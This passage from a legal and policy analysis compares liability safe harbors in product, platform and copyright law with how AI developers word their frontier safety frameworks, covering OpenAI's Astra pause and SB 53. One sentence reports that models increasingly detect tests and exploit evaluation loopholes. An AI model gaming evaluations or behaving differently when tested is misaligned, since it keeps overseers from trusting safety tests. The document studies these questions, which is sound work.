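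A Texas appeals court applied this law in *Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc. v. Reavis* (Nowell, 2021). A driver had hit the back of the Reavis family's Lexus at more than 45 miles an hour. The front seats gave way, the parents slid backward, and their heads struck their two young children, who suffered severe brain injuries. Toyota argued that the car met or exceeded every relevant federal standard.

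The family's expert showed the jury videos of a lawn chair and a banquet chair passing the federal seatback strength test. Toyota's seat exceeded the requirement by more than 600%, which suggested that even manufacturers considered it too low. The standard had not changed significantly since 1967, and one of Toyota's experts agreed that the strength requirement was inadequate on its own.

Toyota replied that the family had not shown that the other applicable standards, such as those for seat belts, were inadequate. The court held that one inadequate standard was enough. It also found evidence that Toyota had misled two senators who asked about seatback failures in 2016, and noted an internal document that listed delays to safety regulations as a "win". The court upheld $98.7 million in compensation and $95.2 million in punitive damages against Toyota Motor.

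Three years later, the Texas Supreme Court made the presumption harder to defeat in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, a case about a detachable seat belt that had left a passenger paralyzed. In tests by the passenger's lawyers, 50 of 53 people fastened the belt incorrectly. But federal regulators had expressly allowed the design after considering the risk of misuse, and Lehrmann's majority opinion held that evidence of a dangerous design does not by itself prove the standard inadequate.

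A plaintiff can still succeed by showing, for example, that regulators ignored an important risk or that new data has made their standard obsolete. In *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, Blacklock wrote in a concurrence that juries keep "wide latitude" to reject a federal standard, but the dissent argued that the majority had in effect made the presumption conclusive.

The evidence in *Reavis* might still be enough, because new data is more likely to undermine a seatback standard from 1967 than a recent one. Gupta Wessler (2025), a brief by the plaintiff's lawyers in another seatback case, argues that the standard is still inadequate and notes that Congress ordered regulators in 2021 to update it.

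Illinois SB 3444 offered injured people no comparable way to challenge a developer's protocol as inadequate. If it had, courts could not easily apply the *Milburn* approach, which examines how a federal agency weighed the risks, because a developer's own protocol would have no agency record. A court would have to judge the protocol's text directly or rely on whatever reasons the developer chose to write down.

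## Online platforms: Section 230 and the copyright safe harbor

American law gives online platforms two main protections from lawsuits over what their users post. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, protects a platform from most of these suits whatever its own rules say. The copyright safe harbor, which followed in 1998, applies only if a platform has a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers and carries it out. The platform writes that policy itself, so the copyright safe harbor is much closer than Section 230 to the bills that would protect AI developers for following their own documents.

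### Protection whatever the rules say

Congress passed Section 230 partly because a company's published rules had counted against it in court. Prodigy, an early online service, advertised itself as suitable for families, published content guidelines and screened messages for offensive words. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court held that this control made Prodigy a publisher, so a brokerage firm could sue it over a user's defamatory posts. The Department of Justice's *Section by Section*, which explains the department's 2020 proposals to change Section 230, calls the risk that moderating content creates liability the "Moderator's Dilemma". Minnesota's Supreme Court had a similar worry about a streetcar company's internal rules in *Fonda*.

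Under Section 230, courts may not treat a platform as the publisher of something another person posted. A separate provision protects a platform that removes, in good faith, material it considers obscene, harassing, excessively violent or "otherwise objectionable". Neither provision requires the platform to publish rules. If a user defames someone, a platform that bans defamation but never enforces the ban has the same protection as one that allows defamation.

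Section 230 does not cover intellectual property, so Congress wrote a separate safe harbor for copyright.

### A shield that depends on a policy

Section 512 of the Copyright Act leaves copyright owners to find infringing files. To qualify for protection, a site that hosts users' files must promptly remove a file when the copyright owner sends a proper notice. It must also meet other conditions, such as removing any file it already knows to be infringing. Internet access providers have nothing to take down, because files only pass through their networks. But section 512(i) requires every provider that wants protection to have "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy for ending the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", and to tell its customers about the policy.

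In *Ventura Content v. Motherless* (2018), the Ninth Circuit explained why Congress added this condition. Without it, a site could remove each file on request and still operate as a pirate site.

Section 512 does not define "repeat infringer" or "appropriate circumstances", or set how many notices a customer may receive before losing an account. A provider can therefore write a lenient policy. But for as long as the provider offers the service, a court can examine whether it carries out that policy. Illinois SB 3444, by contrast, would have required an AI developer to follow its protocol only until it released the model.

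### Cox's 13 steps

Cox Communications, an internet access provider with about 4.5 million subscribers, had a detailed policy. According to IPWatchdog's *No DMCA safe harbor for Cox's 13-strike policy for terminating repeat infringers*, it worked like this:

| Notices about a subscriber | What Cox did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2–7 | Sent a warning email |
| 8–9 | Limited the subscriber to a warning page until they clicked to acknowledge it |
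| 10–11 | Suspended service until the subscriber called a technician |
| 12 | Suspended service until the subscriber spoke to a specialized technician |
| 13 | Suspended service and considered termination for the first time |

Cox reset its count of notices every six months, so a subscriber could receive 24 a year without Cox considering termination, which was never automatic.

BMG, which owns music copyrights, sued Cox over its subscribers' file sharing. BMG's agent had sent Cox millions of notices, but Cox had blacklisted the agent over settlement language in the notices and had deleted or ignored them. Cox argued that "repeat infringer" meant only someone a court had found to infringe, which would have covered very few subscribers. In *BMG v. Cox* (2018), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that reading and held that Cox did not qualify for the safe harbor.

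Lawyers disagreed about whether Cox's policy was inadequate or Cox had only failed to carry it out. In the comments on IPWatchdog's article, Gene Quinn argued that the court had found 13 strikes too lenient. Mitch Stoltz replied that Cox lost because it quickly restored customers it had terminated. The passages they quote mostly support Stoltz. The court wrote that Cox had "formally adopted" a policy but "made every effort to avoid reasonably implementing" it. It also wrote that providers need flexibility in writing their policies, and it quoted an internal email in which a Cox manager called reactivating terminated customers an "unwritten semi-policy".

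Cox's conduct in a later case also suggests that the written steps meant little. Record labels sent Cox more than 163,000 notices in 2013 and 2014. In those years, Cox terminated 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for nonpayment, according to Ochoa in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*.

### Motherless and the unwritten policy

Six weeks after the decision against Cox, a court granted safe harbor protection to Motherless, an adult website with a much vaguer policy than Cox's. The site had 12.6 million pictures and videos, about 750,000 active users and one employee, its owner Joshua Lange. Ventura, a film company, found 33 clips from its movies on the site and sued without first sending a notice. Lange asked for the clips' web addresses and, on the day he received them, deleted the clips.

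The site's published policy was to terminate repeat infringers "when appropriate", which adds almost nothing to the words of the statute. Lange had no written criteria, but testified that he weighed seven factors, including the number of complaints, the time between them and whether the user seemed to be infringing deliberately. He usually terminated a user after two notices, but might make a "gut decision" to do so after one.

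The Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Motherless. The majority reasoned that the law requires a platform to inform users of "a policy" but does not require it to write down the details. A larger company might need written instructions for its staff, but Lange made every termination decision himself. The majority also relied on his estimate that he had terminated between 1,320 and 1,980 users for alleged infringement, and on the fact that the record showed only nine alleged repeat infringers he had missed. The judges admitted having doubts about such a casual system, but Ventura had not produced enough evidence to require a trial.

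Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented, arguing that no one could seriously call a "gut decision" process a policy. Lange had described his approach inconsistently and had once claimed to have an automated system that did not exist. Rawlinson also distrusted the small number of documented failures, since a site with poor records would document few of them and Motherless could not identify its anonymous uploaders at all. She wanted a trial, and argued that courts should read a safe harbor narrowly because it is an exception to ordinary liability.

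The dissent inadvertently shows why a company might prefer vague wording. Lange had once said the site terminated an account after more than one notice. One of its biggest uploaders kept an account until the fourth notice, and Rawlinson cited this as evidence that Lange had broken his own rule. The same delay was much harder to call a breach of the published wording, "when appropriate".

Still, these two cases do not show that vague policies generally do better in court. Cox lost mainly because of its conduct, whereas Lange personally reviewed notices and terminated many more users than Cox did. Cox's 32 terminations would have looked just as bad if its published policy had said only "when appropriate".

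In May 2020, the US Copyright Office published a review of section 512, which concluded that courts had interpreted the law too favorably to platforms. The Office disagreed with the *Motherless* decision and recommended that Congress clarify that a provider needs a clear, documented and public policy on repeat infringers. That would help copyright owners see what a platform had promised. But Motherless, the platform in that case, had already published a sentence about repeat infringers, so requiring a written policy would achieve little unless the law also required platforms to state their criteria.

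### How Cox v. Sony reduced the value of the safe harbor

The record labels' case against Cox ended in a $1 billion verdict, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed it on March 25, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowingly continuing to serve an infringing customer is not enough. Cox had lost the safe harbor because it did not carry out its policy, but under this rule it was not liable even without that protection.

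The labels argued that Congress would not have created a safe harbor unless providers could be liable in cases like this. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, answered that the safe harbor is a defense and creates no liability. Under the statute, failing to qualify for it also must not count against a provider's other defenses.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, but on narrower grounds. In a passage Ochoa quotes, she warned that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence" because access providers no longer face any realistic risk of liability for their customers' infringement. A provider therefore has little reason to maintain a policy that protects it from lawsuits it would win anyway.

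Others disagree about how providers will respond. The National Law Review considers the incentive to maintain and enforce these policies "substantially weakened". Shira Perlmutter, head of the Copyright Office, told senators in May that the ruling had "altered the incentives" for providers to curb infringement, according to Complete Music Update's *This may be the “moment” to rewrite copyright law* (2026). But Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, expects most providers to keep following the conditions as an extra layer of protection. Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, denies that the Supreme Court told providers to ignore infringement.

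The threat of lawsuits has receded. The labels dropped their cases against Verizon and Altice within weeks, and the access provider RCN says it is the defendant in the last major-label case of this kind (Van der Sar, *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*). No provider appears to have announced that it is abandoning its repeat-infringer policy, but providers have little reason to announce this, since they could leave the policy on their websites and stop terminating accounts.

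The ruling could therefore become a natural experiment. *Getting Online Copyright Right* notes that the ruling's implications are clearest for companies that only carry traffic, and less certain for hosts of users' files, such as YouTube. Researchers could compare how the two groups change their policies after March 2026. They would also need termination records, because a company could greatly change its conduct without changing its policy.

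A provider's marketing may now matter more than its termination policy, because its advertising can show that it encouraged infringement. The Ukrainian hosting company Virtual Systems once advertised "DMCA Ignored" services, referring to the law that contains the safe harbor. The broadcaster DISH accused it of ignoring more than 500 notices and won a default judgment of nearly $42 million. Van der Sar reports in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment* that a federal judge refused to throw out the judgment after the Cox ruling.

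### Promises that escape Section 230

Section 230 stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts, but a platform can still be liable for breaking its own promise. The leading case is *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo, with nude photographs and her work contact details. After Barnes had complained for months, a Yahoo executive said she would personally take the complaint to the department responsible, which would deal with it. According to Barnes, the profiles stayed up for about two more months.

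The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a claim that Yahoo was negligent in failing to remove the profiles. The court allowed a claim based on the executive's promise, because the duty to keep it came from what Yahoo had told Barnes, not from its role as a publisher. It added that a general policy of monitoring content would not create this kind of liability, and that a company could easily avoid it by disclaiming any intention to be bound.

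In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the same court applied this reasoning to a platform's standard terms. Two Facebook users who had lost money to fraudulent advertisements argued that Meta had promised in its terms to act against such ads. The court held that Section 230 did not bar their contract claims, to the extent that Meta had bound itself to "take appropriate action" against scams. That phrase is vague, so a platform can't rely on vague wording to keep its immunity. But the court decided only that the claims could proceed, and the users would still have to prove that Meta had made a binding promise and that its response was not "appropriate".

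*Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024) involved a more specific promise. Yolo, an anonymous messaging app for teenagers, told users that it would ban people who harassed others and reveal their identities. Carson Bride, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after receiving abusive messages through the app. His family and other users alleged that Yolo never intended to keep its promise and could not have kept it with about ten employees and ten million daily users. The Ninth Circuit allowed their misrepresentation claims over the promise but rejected their claim that an anonymous app for teenagers was defective by design.

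These rulings give a platform a strong reason to promise less. Suppose a platform writes, "We remove fake profiles within 48 hours of a complaint." If it takes two months, the victim may be able to sue. If the platform had written, "We may remove fake profiles at our discretion," Section 230 would probably defeat the victim's case. Courts already treat vague assurances more leniently than specific ones in deception cases, but Section 230 widens that difference because a victim without a promise to rely on usually has no other claim against the platform.

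No published study appears to have tested whether platforms reworded their promises after *Barnes*, *Calise* or *Bride*. Platforms used cautious language well before the 2024 decisions. Motherless's terms, for example, reserved "the right (but not the obligation)" to delete content "in their sole discretion". A researcher who found similar language today would have to check when it first appeared. Platforms also revise their terms when they add features or when foreign laws change, so a revision in late 2024 could have another cause.

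### The 2020 proposal to protect particular terms

In 2020, the Department of Justice proposed tying part of Section 230's protection to what a platform had written. A platform would have kept its immunity for removing content only if it acted in "good faith", which the proposal defined by four requirements:

- Its public terms had to state its moderation criteria "plainly, and with particularity".
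- The removal had to be consistent with those terms and with the platform's other official statements.
- The platform could not act on a pretext, or treat similar content differently on purpose.
- It had to give the user an explanation and a chance to respond, with exceptions for matters such as law enforcement.

Critics predicted that platforms would respond by writing broader or vaguer terms, and broader terms seem more likely. A platform that banned only "videos that teach viewers how to injure themselves" would risk its immunity by removing a video that glorified self-injury without teaching it. The platform would therefore have reason to ban every related kind of content in advance, even if it expected to leave most of it up. An AI developer would also choose the text that is easiest to comply with, but this would usually be narrower text, because its document lists duties, while a platform's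 terms mostly list powers.

The proposal contained some protection against this. Courts could have rejected vague terms for lacking particularity, and a platform with very broad terms would have had to explain why it removed one post and deliberately left up a similar one. The proposal would also have replaced "otherwise objectionable" with a short list of additional categories, including material that promotes terrorism or self-harm. A platform would not have been immune for removing content outside the statutory categories, however broad its terms. Congress never enacted the proposal, so nobody knows how platforms would have responded.

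### What Section 230 can teach about AI specifications

Supporters and critics of AI safe harbors can both cite Section 230, but the immunity it provides is unconditional. It might help predict whether immune companies invest more or take less care. It can't show whether companies write weaker specifications to qualify for immunity, because writing a specification doesn't affect a platform's immunity under Section 230.

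It does show that companies write and enforce some rules without a legal reward. Lange removed one category of content partly because European advertisers had raised concerns about it, and advertising provided 85% of his site's income. An AI developer's customers might apply similar pressure, although they would have more trouble seeing a model's hidden risks than advertisers have seeing what is on a website.

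The RISE Act would preserve claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation, so a developer could be immune for an error but liable for lying about how often errors occur. This would encourage cautious wording, as *Barnes* does for platforms. But unlike a platform, which can avoid promises by saying nothing, a developer would have to publish its model's instructions and known failures under the Act.

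Section 512(i) is the better comparison for a safe harbor based on a company's own document. Its cases suggest that courts will tolerate a loosely worded policy but may withdraw protection from a company that plainly doesn't follow it. Courts could judge whether a company followed its policy partly by comparing the number of accounts it had closed with the complaints it had received. A court would find it harder to check an AI developer's promise to take "appropriate measures" against a catastrophe that has never happened.

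## What frontier AI safety frameworks commit developers to

A court would have to establish what an AI developer promised before it could judge whether the developer had followed its safety framework. Twelve companies have published frameworks since an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and researchers have examined many of the promises line by line.

### How a framework is built

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, a risk must plausibly lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be measurable, depend on AI more recent than 2021's tools, and cause harm that is immediate or irreversible. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not meet these criteria.

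Each category has capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the developer has to act. A model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It has "Critical" capability if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole engineering process without people.

OpenAI runs automated tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it sets in advance the scores that would suggest a crossing. It may follow these tests with slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. It then decides using "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, rather than the scores alone.

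Developers commit to applying safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI may not release a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model with Critical capability, that requirement also applies during development.

Under the framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate can reject the recommendation or decide without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

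OpenAI also reserves an exception for competition. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The duty to announce is the easiest of these conditions to enforce, since a leaked memo showing a secret reduction would prove a breach.

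*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that developers design the commitments, define the risks and select the evaluation criteria themselves, although it credits them with investing more in safety than any law required.

### How the frameworks score

The most detailed assessment comes from the research organization SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, another scored the fourth, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

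| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
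| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The bottom row is the most useful because it doesn't depend on comparing AI with nuclear power. A company that copied the best existing text on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Taken together, the industry's published commitments are therefore much stronger than any single company's.

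Stelling and colleagues found discretionary language in the commitments that would be most burdensome to keep. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when writing about pausing development. xAI, for instance, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". No company scored above 50% on its commitment to stop development when safeguards prove inadequate.

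Companies also promised to develop some safeguards later instead of describing them. Anthropic wrote that it would develop plans to audit its security program, and Google DeepMind promised "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations". No company set a clear numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking 99% of attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help.

The scores are an imperfect measure of strategic drafting. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each commitment was present but did not assess its quality, so even a very lenient threshold could earn credit. A careful company scores badly if its document is brief, and a company can score well for detailed promises that it breaks. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

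SaferAI also disclosed that it had contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but they see this exposure as part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

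### Whether OpenAI's framework guarantees anything

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classified the framework's provisions by how strongly each one pushes OpenAI's leadership, safety group or board toward an action. The weakest provisions "allow" the action, stronger ones "request" it, and the strongest "demand" it. The researchers concluded that the framework requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and demands evaluation of none.

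The second half of that conclusion follows largely from how they define a "demand", which is something nobody can work around. They reason that the framework cannot make one because it is only a PDF file. By this test, even the strictest policy would demand nothing. The first half is fair, but the framework's narrow scope is deliberate. They compared it with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk that includes discrimination and environmental harm, but OpenAI wrote the framework for catastrophes. They acknowledge that OpenAI tests for some other risks, such as bias, elsewhere.

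The decision-making clauses in OpenAI's framework expressly let the chief executive act without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster". If a law gave OpenAI immunity for adhering to the framework, as Illinois SB 3444 might have done, the company could argue that it had adhered even when its chief executive overruled every safety recommendation. Under the framework, the board "may" intervene but does not have to.

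### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing, security and research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on whether evidence they had published by the end of 2024 showed that they had kept these commitments. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024.

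Wang and colleagues could not score the commitments as written, because the text gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough. They first had to break the text into 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, one commitment was to "empowering trust and safety teams", and a company could claim to have kept it by giving a team a larger budget or a veto over releases, or even by just renaming it. A court enforcing such a promise would also have to decide what counts as keeping it, and the company would argue for a lower standard.

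A company can score low and still have kept its commitments. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but a zero meant only that Wang and colleagues had not found enough public evidence. The companies had promised to protect the weights but had not promised to publish how, and publishing too much could help thieves.

The White House commitments were vague even though they carried no penalties of their own. Vague wording can therefore occur without legal penalties, though penalties might make it worse.

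### Three clauses and how to prove a breach

The following clauses show how much an outsider would need to know to catch a developer breaking its framework.

G42 made a precise commitment to "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework". An outsider could identify a breach by knowing only whether an independent auditor had completed an audit that year. Readers might disagree about whether a particular auditor was independent, but they would agree that a year with no audit was a breach. The commitment is still limited because the audits don't test whether the framework is strict enough. If the framework allowed a dangerous release, an auditor could confirm that G42 had complied with it.

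OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers help that enables "novice" actors to create "known" threats. A model that helped a trained virologist recreate a known virus, but was too technical to help a novice, would not meet the High threshold on that ground. Unless it could do all the work itself, it would not meet the Critical threshold either, because that threshold covers help to experts only when the threat is new. OpenAI has a plausible reason to focus on novices, since far more people have basic training than expertise.

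To show that a model had crossed this threshold, an outsider would need a trial in which some novices used the model and others used only the tools of 2021. The outsider and the developer would also have to agree on how large a difference was "meaningful". Still, the clause is easier to test because it names the type of user. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes industry thresholds for often not specifying the type of user, so that a developer could test a model with novices and underestimate what experts could do with it.

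If a model reaches Critical capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would be adequate. This clause is vague, although the word "halt" makes it look precise. OpenAI had to apply it in August 2026.

OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model, Astra. It paused internal Astra activities that did not meet its new security requirements and allowed others to continue, which Axios described as slowing development in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By August 18, OpenAI had paused two weeks of one kind of training and was holding back its largest planned run of another, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its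 safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI eventually concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

A critic could argue that OpenAI broke its framework because some work on a Critical model continued. OpenAI could reply that "cannot rule out" is not a finding that the model has crossed the threshold. It could also reply that the halt lasts only until it has "specified" adequate standards, which it might have done on the day it announced the new controls.

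To settle the argument, an outsider would need OpenAI's internal records of when it decided that Astra was Critical, when it approved standards for a Critical model, and what work it did on Astra between those dates. The outsider would also need to know whether "development" includes testing or using the model inside the company.

OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it "expect[s]" to update the document before any of its models reaches this level. On August 18, Axios reported that OpenAI had yet to rewrite it. If OpenAI had written "will" instead of "expect", it might have broken a promise.

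### The case for flexible wording

The best reason for flexible wording is that the tests are immature. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A test may therefore miss a dangerous ability. A developer that promised to follow a particular test could end up releasing a model that passed it but that its own experts distrusted.

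A rigid threshold can also distort risk assessment, an argument Stelling and colleagues mention when discussing Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. If a score above the threshold would stop a valuable release, everyone involved has a reason to find a lower one. Suppose a developer promises to withhold any model that successfully guides a novice through a dangerous task in more than 5 of 100 trials. A model whose long-run success rate is 6% has about a 44% chance of passing. If the developer can run the test twice and report the better result, that chance rises to about 69%. A reviewer free to use judgment could treat a score near the threshold as a warning.

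Judgment can also lead a company to act before it has proof. OpenAI strengthened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out Critical capability.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. This concern might justify an exception like OpenAI's. But if several companies measure their risks against one another, each reduction in safeguards makes the next one easier to justify.

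Stelling and colleagues conclude that flexible wording suits a framework meant mainly to help a company learn, but is a more serious problem if outsiders are supposed to hold the company to it. California's SB 53 uses frameworks to hold companies accountable. A developer could serve both purposes by keeping its thresholds flexible while committing firmly to procedures, such as who reviews each test and when the company will publish the result.

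### Honest uncertainty and strategic vagueness

A developer can justify a vague threshold by pointing to immature tests, but that doesn't justify being vague about who makes decisions, because other industries have long had boards, risk officers and auditors. The best governance commitments in the SaferAI study together score 75%, yet the median company scored 20%, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. In risk analysis, where the science is newer, the best commitments together score only 39%. Vague wording is therefore more suspicious in the governance sections, although some companies may have good governance that they didn't describe.

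In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to translate the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into numbers that an outsider could audit. They found too little evidence to support any number for biology. This suggests that a company that uses the phrase "meaningful assistance" in its biological weapons threshold may be as precise as the evidence allows.

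A measurable threshold has been proposed for AI that automates AI research, based on how much a model speeds up the existing rate of progress. Google DeepMind's framework once gave "2x" as an example of a substantial acceleration, but a revision removed the figure. Uncertainty is a weaker excuse for omitting a number here, though DeepMind may have decided that its figure was wrong.

Cybersecurity falls in between. Anterola and colleagues could build a model of the expected harm, but they had to estimate many of its values using their own judgment. They found that the three companies' thresholds measure different things. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the additional harm a model would be expected to cause, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic admitted in version 2.2 of its framework that its threshold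 for cyberattacks was "not clear at present", and it removed the category in version 3.0 without setting one. Admitting this was more honest than writing a vague threshold, but Anthropic set no deadline for resolving the question, so it broke no promise by dropping the category.

A company's private documents can show whether it could have been more precise in its safety framework. OpenAI sets scores in advance for its automated tests but leaves them out of its framework. It may have a legitimate reason, since tests become outdated and it would have to keep revising the document. An auditor could check this by asking for the scores and when OpenAI set them. If the scores had stayed the same for a year, the need for frequent revisions would be a poor explanation for omitting them.

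### What a single score cannot show

None of these scores can show that the law made the wording vague. In April 2025, months before California adopted SB 53 and its penalty, OpenAI published the framework that both SaferAI and Coggins and colleagues examined. OpenAI may still have worried about private lawsuits or future regulation.

Comparing companies doesn't establish whether fear of liability weakens the text of their frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the most likely targets for lawsuits over AI, yet they scored highest, which is the opposite of what one would expect if that fear were the main cause of weak text. But they also have more safety staff and face more public scrutiny than a small developer such as Magic, and those differences could hide a real effect of liability.

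Researchers would need to score the same companies under the same criteria before and after a law took effect, and preferably compare them with companies the law did not cover. SaferAI designed its method to allow repeated scoring. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) has since traced individual commitments from one version of a framework to the next.

Researchers would also have to choose the right document to score. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and Europe. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. A researcher who scored only the Preparedness Framework could find no change, even if OpenAI's lawyers had determined the wording of the new document.

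## What AI developers did when their frameworks became legally binding

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and California can now fine large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. Comparing what developers promised before and after that date tests only part of the case against safe harbors, because the law penalizes developers for departing from their frameworks but grants no immunity for following them. The threat of fines could lead developers to promise less, but the comparison can't show what they would write to earn protection from lawsuits.

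| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Replaces some fixed numbers in its testing rules with general requirements |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Lets itself lower safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes more kinds of insider from the threats its security must withstand |
| August 2025 | xAI | Publishes a full framework with a numerical limit on lying |
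| December 2025 | Anthropic | Publishes a separate framework for SB 53 |
| **January 2026** | | **SB 53 takes effect** |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Calls a clause in its framework ambiguous and adopts the narrower reading |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its unconditional promise to pause |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Publishes a separate framework for California and Europe |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Says it is preparing a new version of its main framework |

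Developers were loosening their frameworks more than a year before the law took effect, so the timing of a change alone is weak evidence that the law caused it. Which document a company changed, and its reasons for changing it, matter more.

### Anthropic's separate document for California

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying the bill would formalize what Anthropic and many other developers already did. It gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. That policy, from September 2023, was the first safety framework of its kind, so it was the obvious candidate for the document California would enforce.

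Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53. Anthropic said it would use the framework for that law and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law.

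The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, objected to this arrangement. Gallagher, writing for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, says the compliance framework is much thinner than the policy and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy in force at the time |
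|---|---|---|
| Status | Anthropic's framework under SB 53 | Voluntary |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that automates AI research |
| When a model becomes more dangerous | It enters a higher tier, with no binding safeguards attached, according to Gallagher | Anthropic must not train or deploy it without adequate safeguards |

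The legally binding document therefore covers more risks but, if Gallagher is right, commits Anthropic to less. SB 53 encourages this because it requires ten headings but barely specifies how strict the text under them must be.

Anthropic also had an innocent reason to separate the documents. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean threats on the scale of human extinction or the destabilization of global systems. California's definition also covers far smaller disasters, those that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it considers most important and deal with other legal requirements elsewhere.

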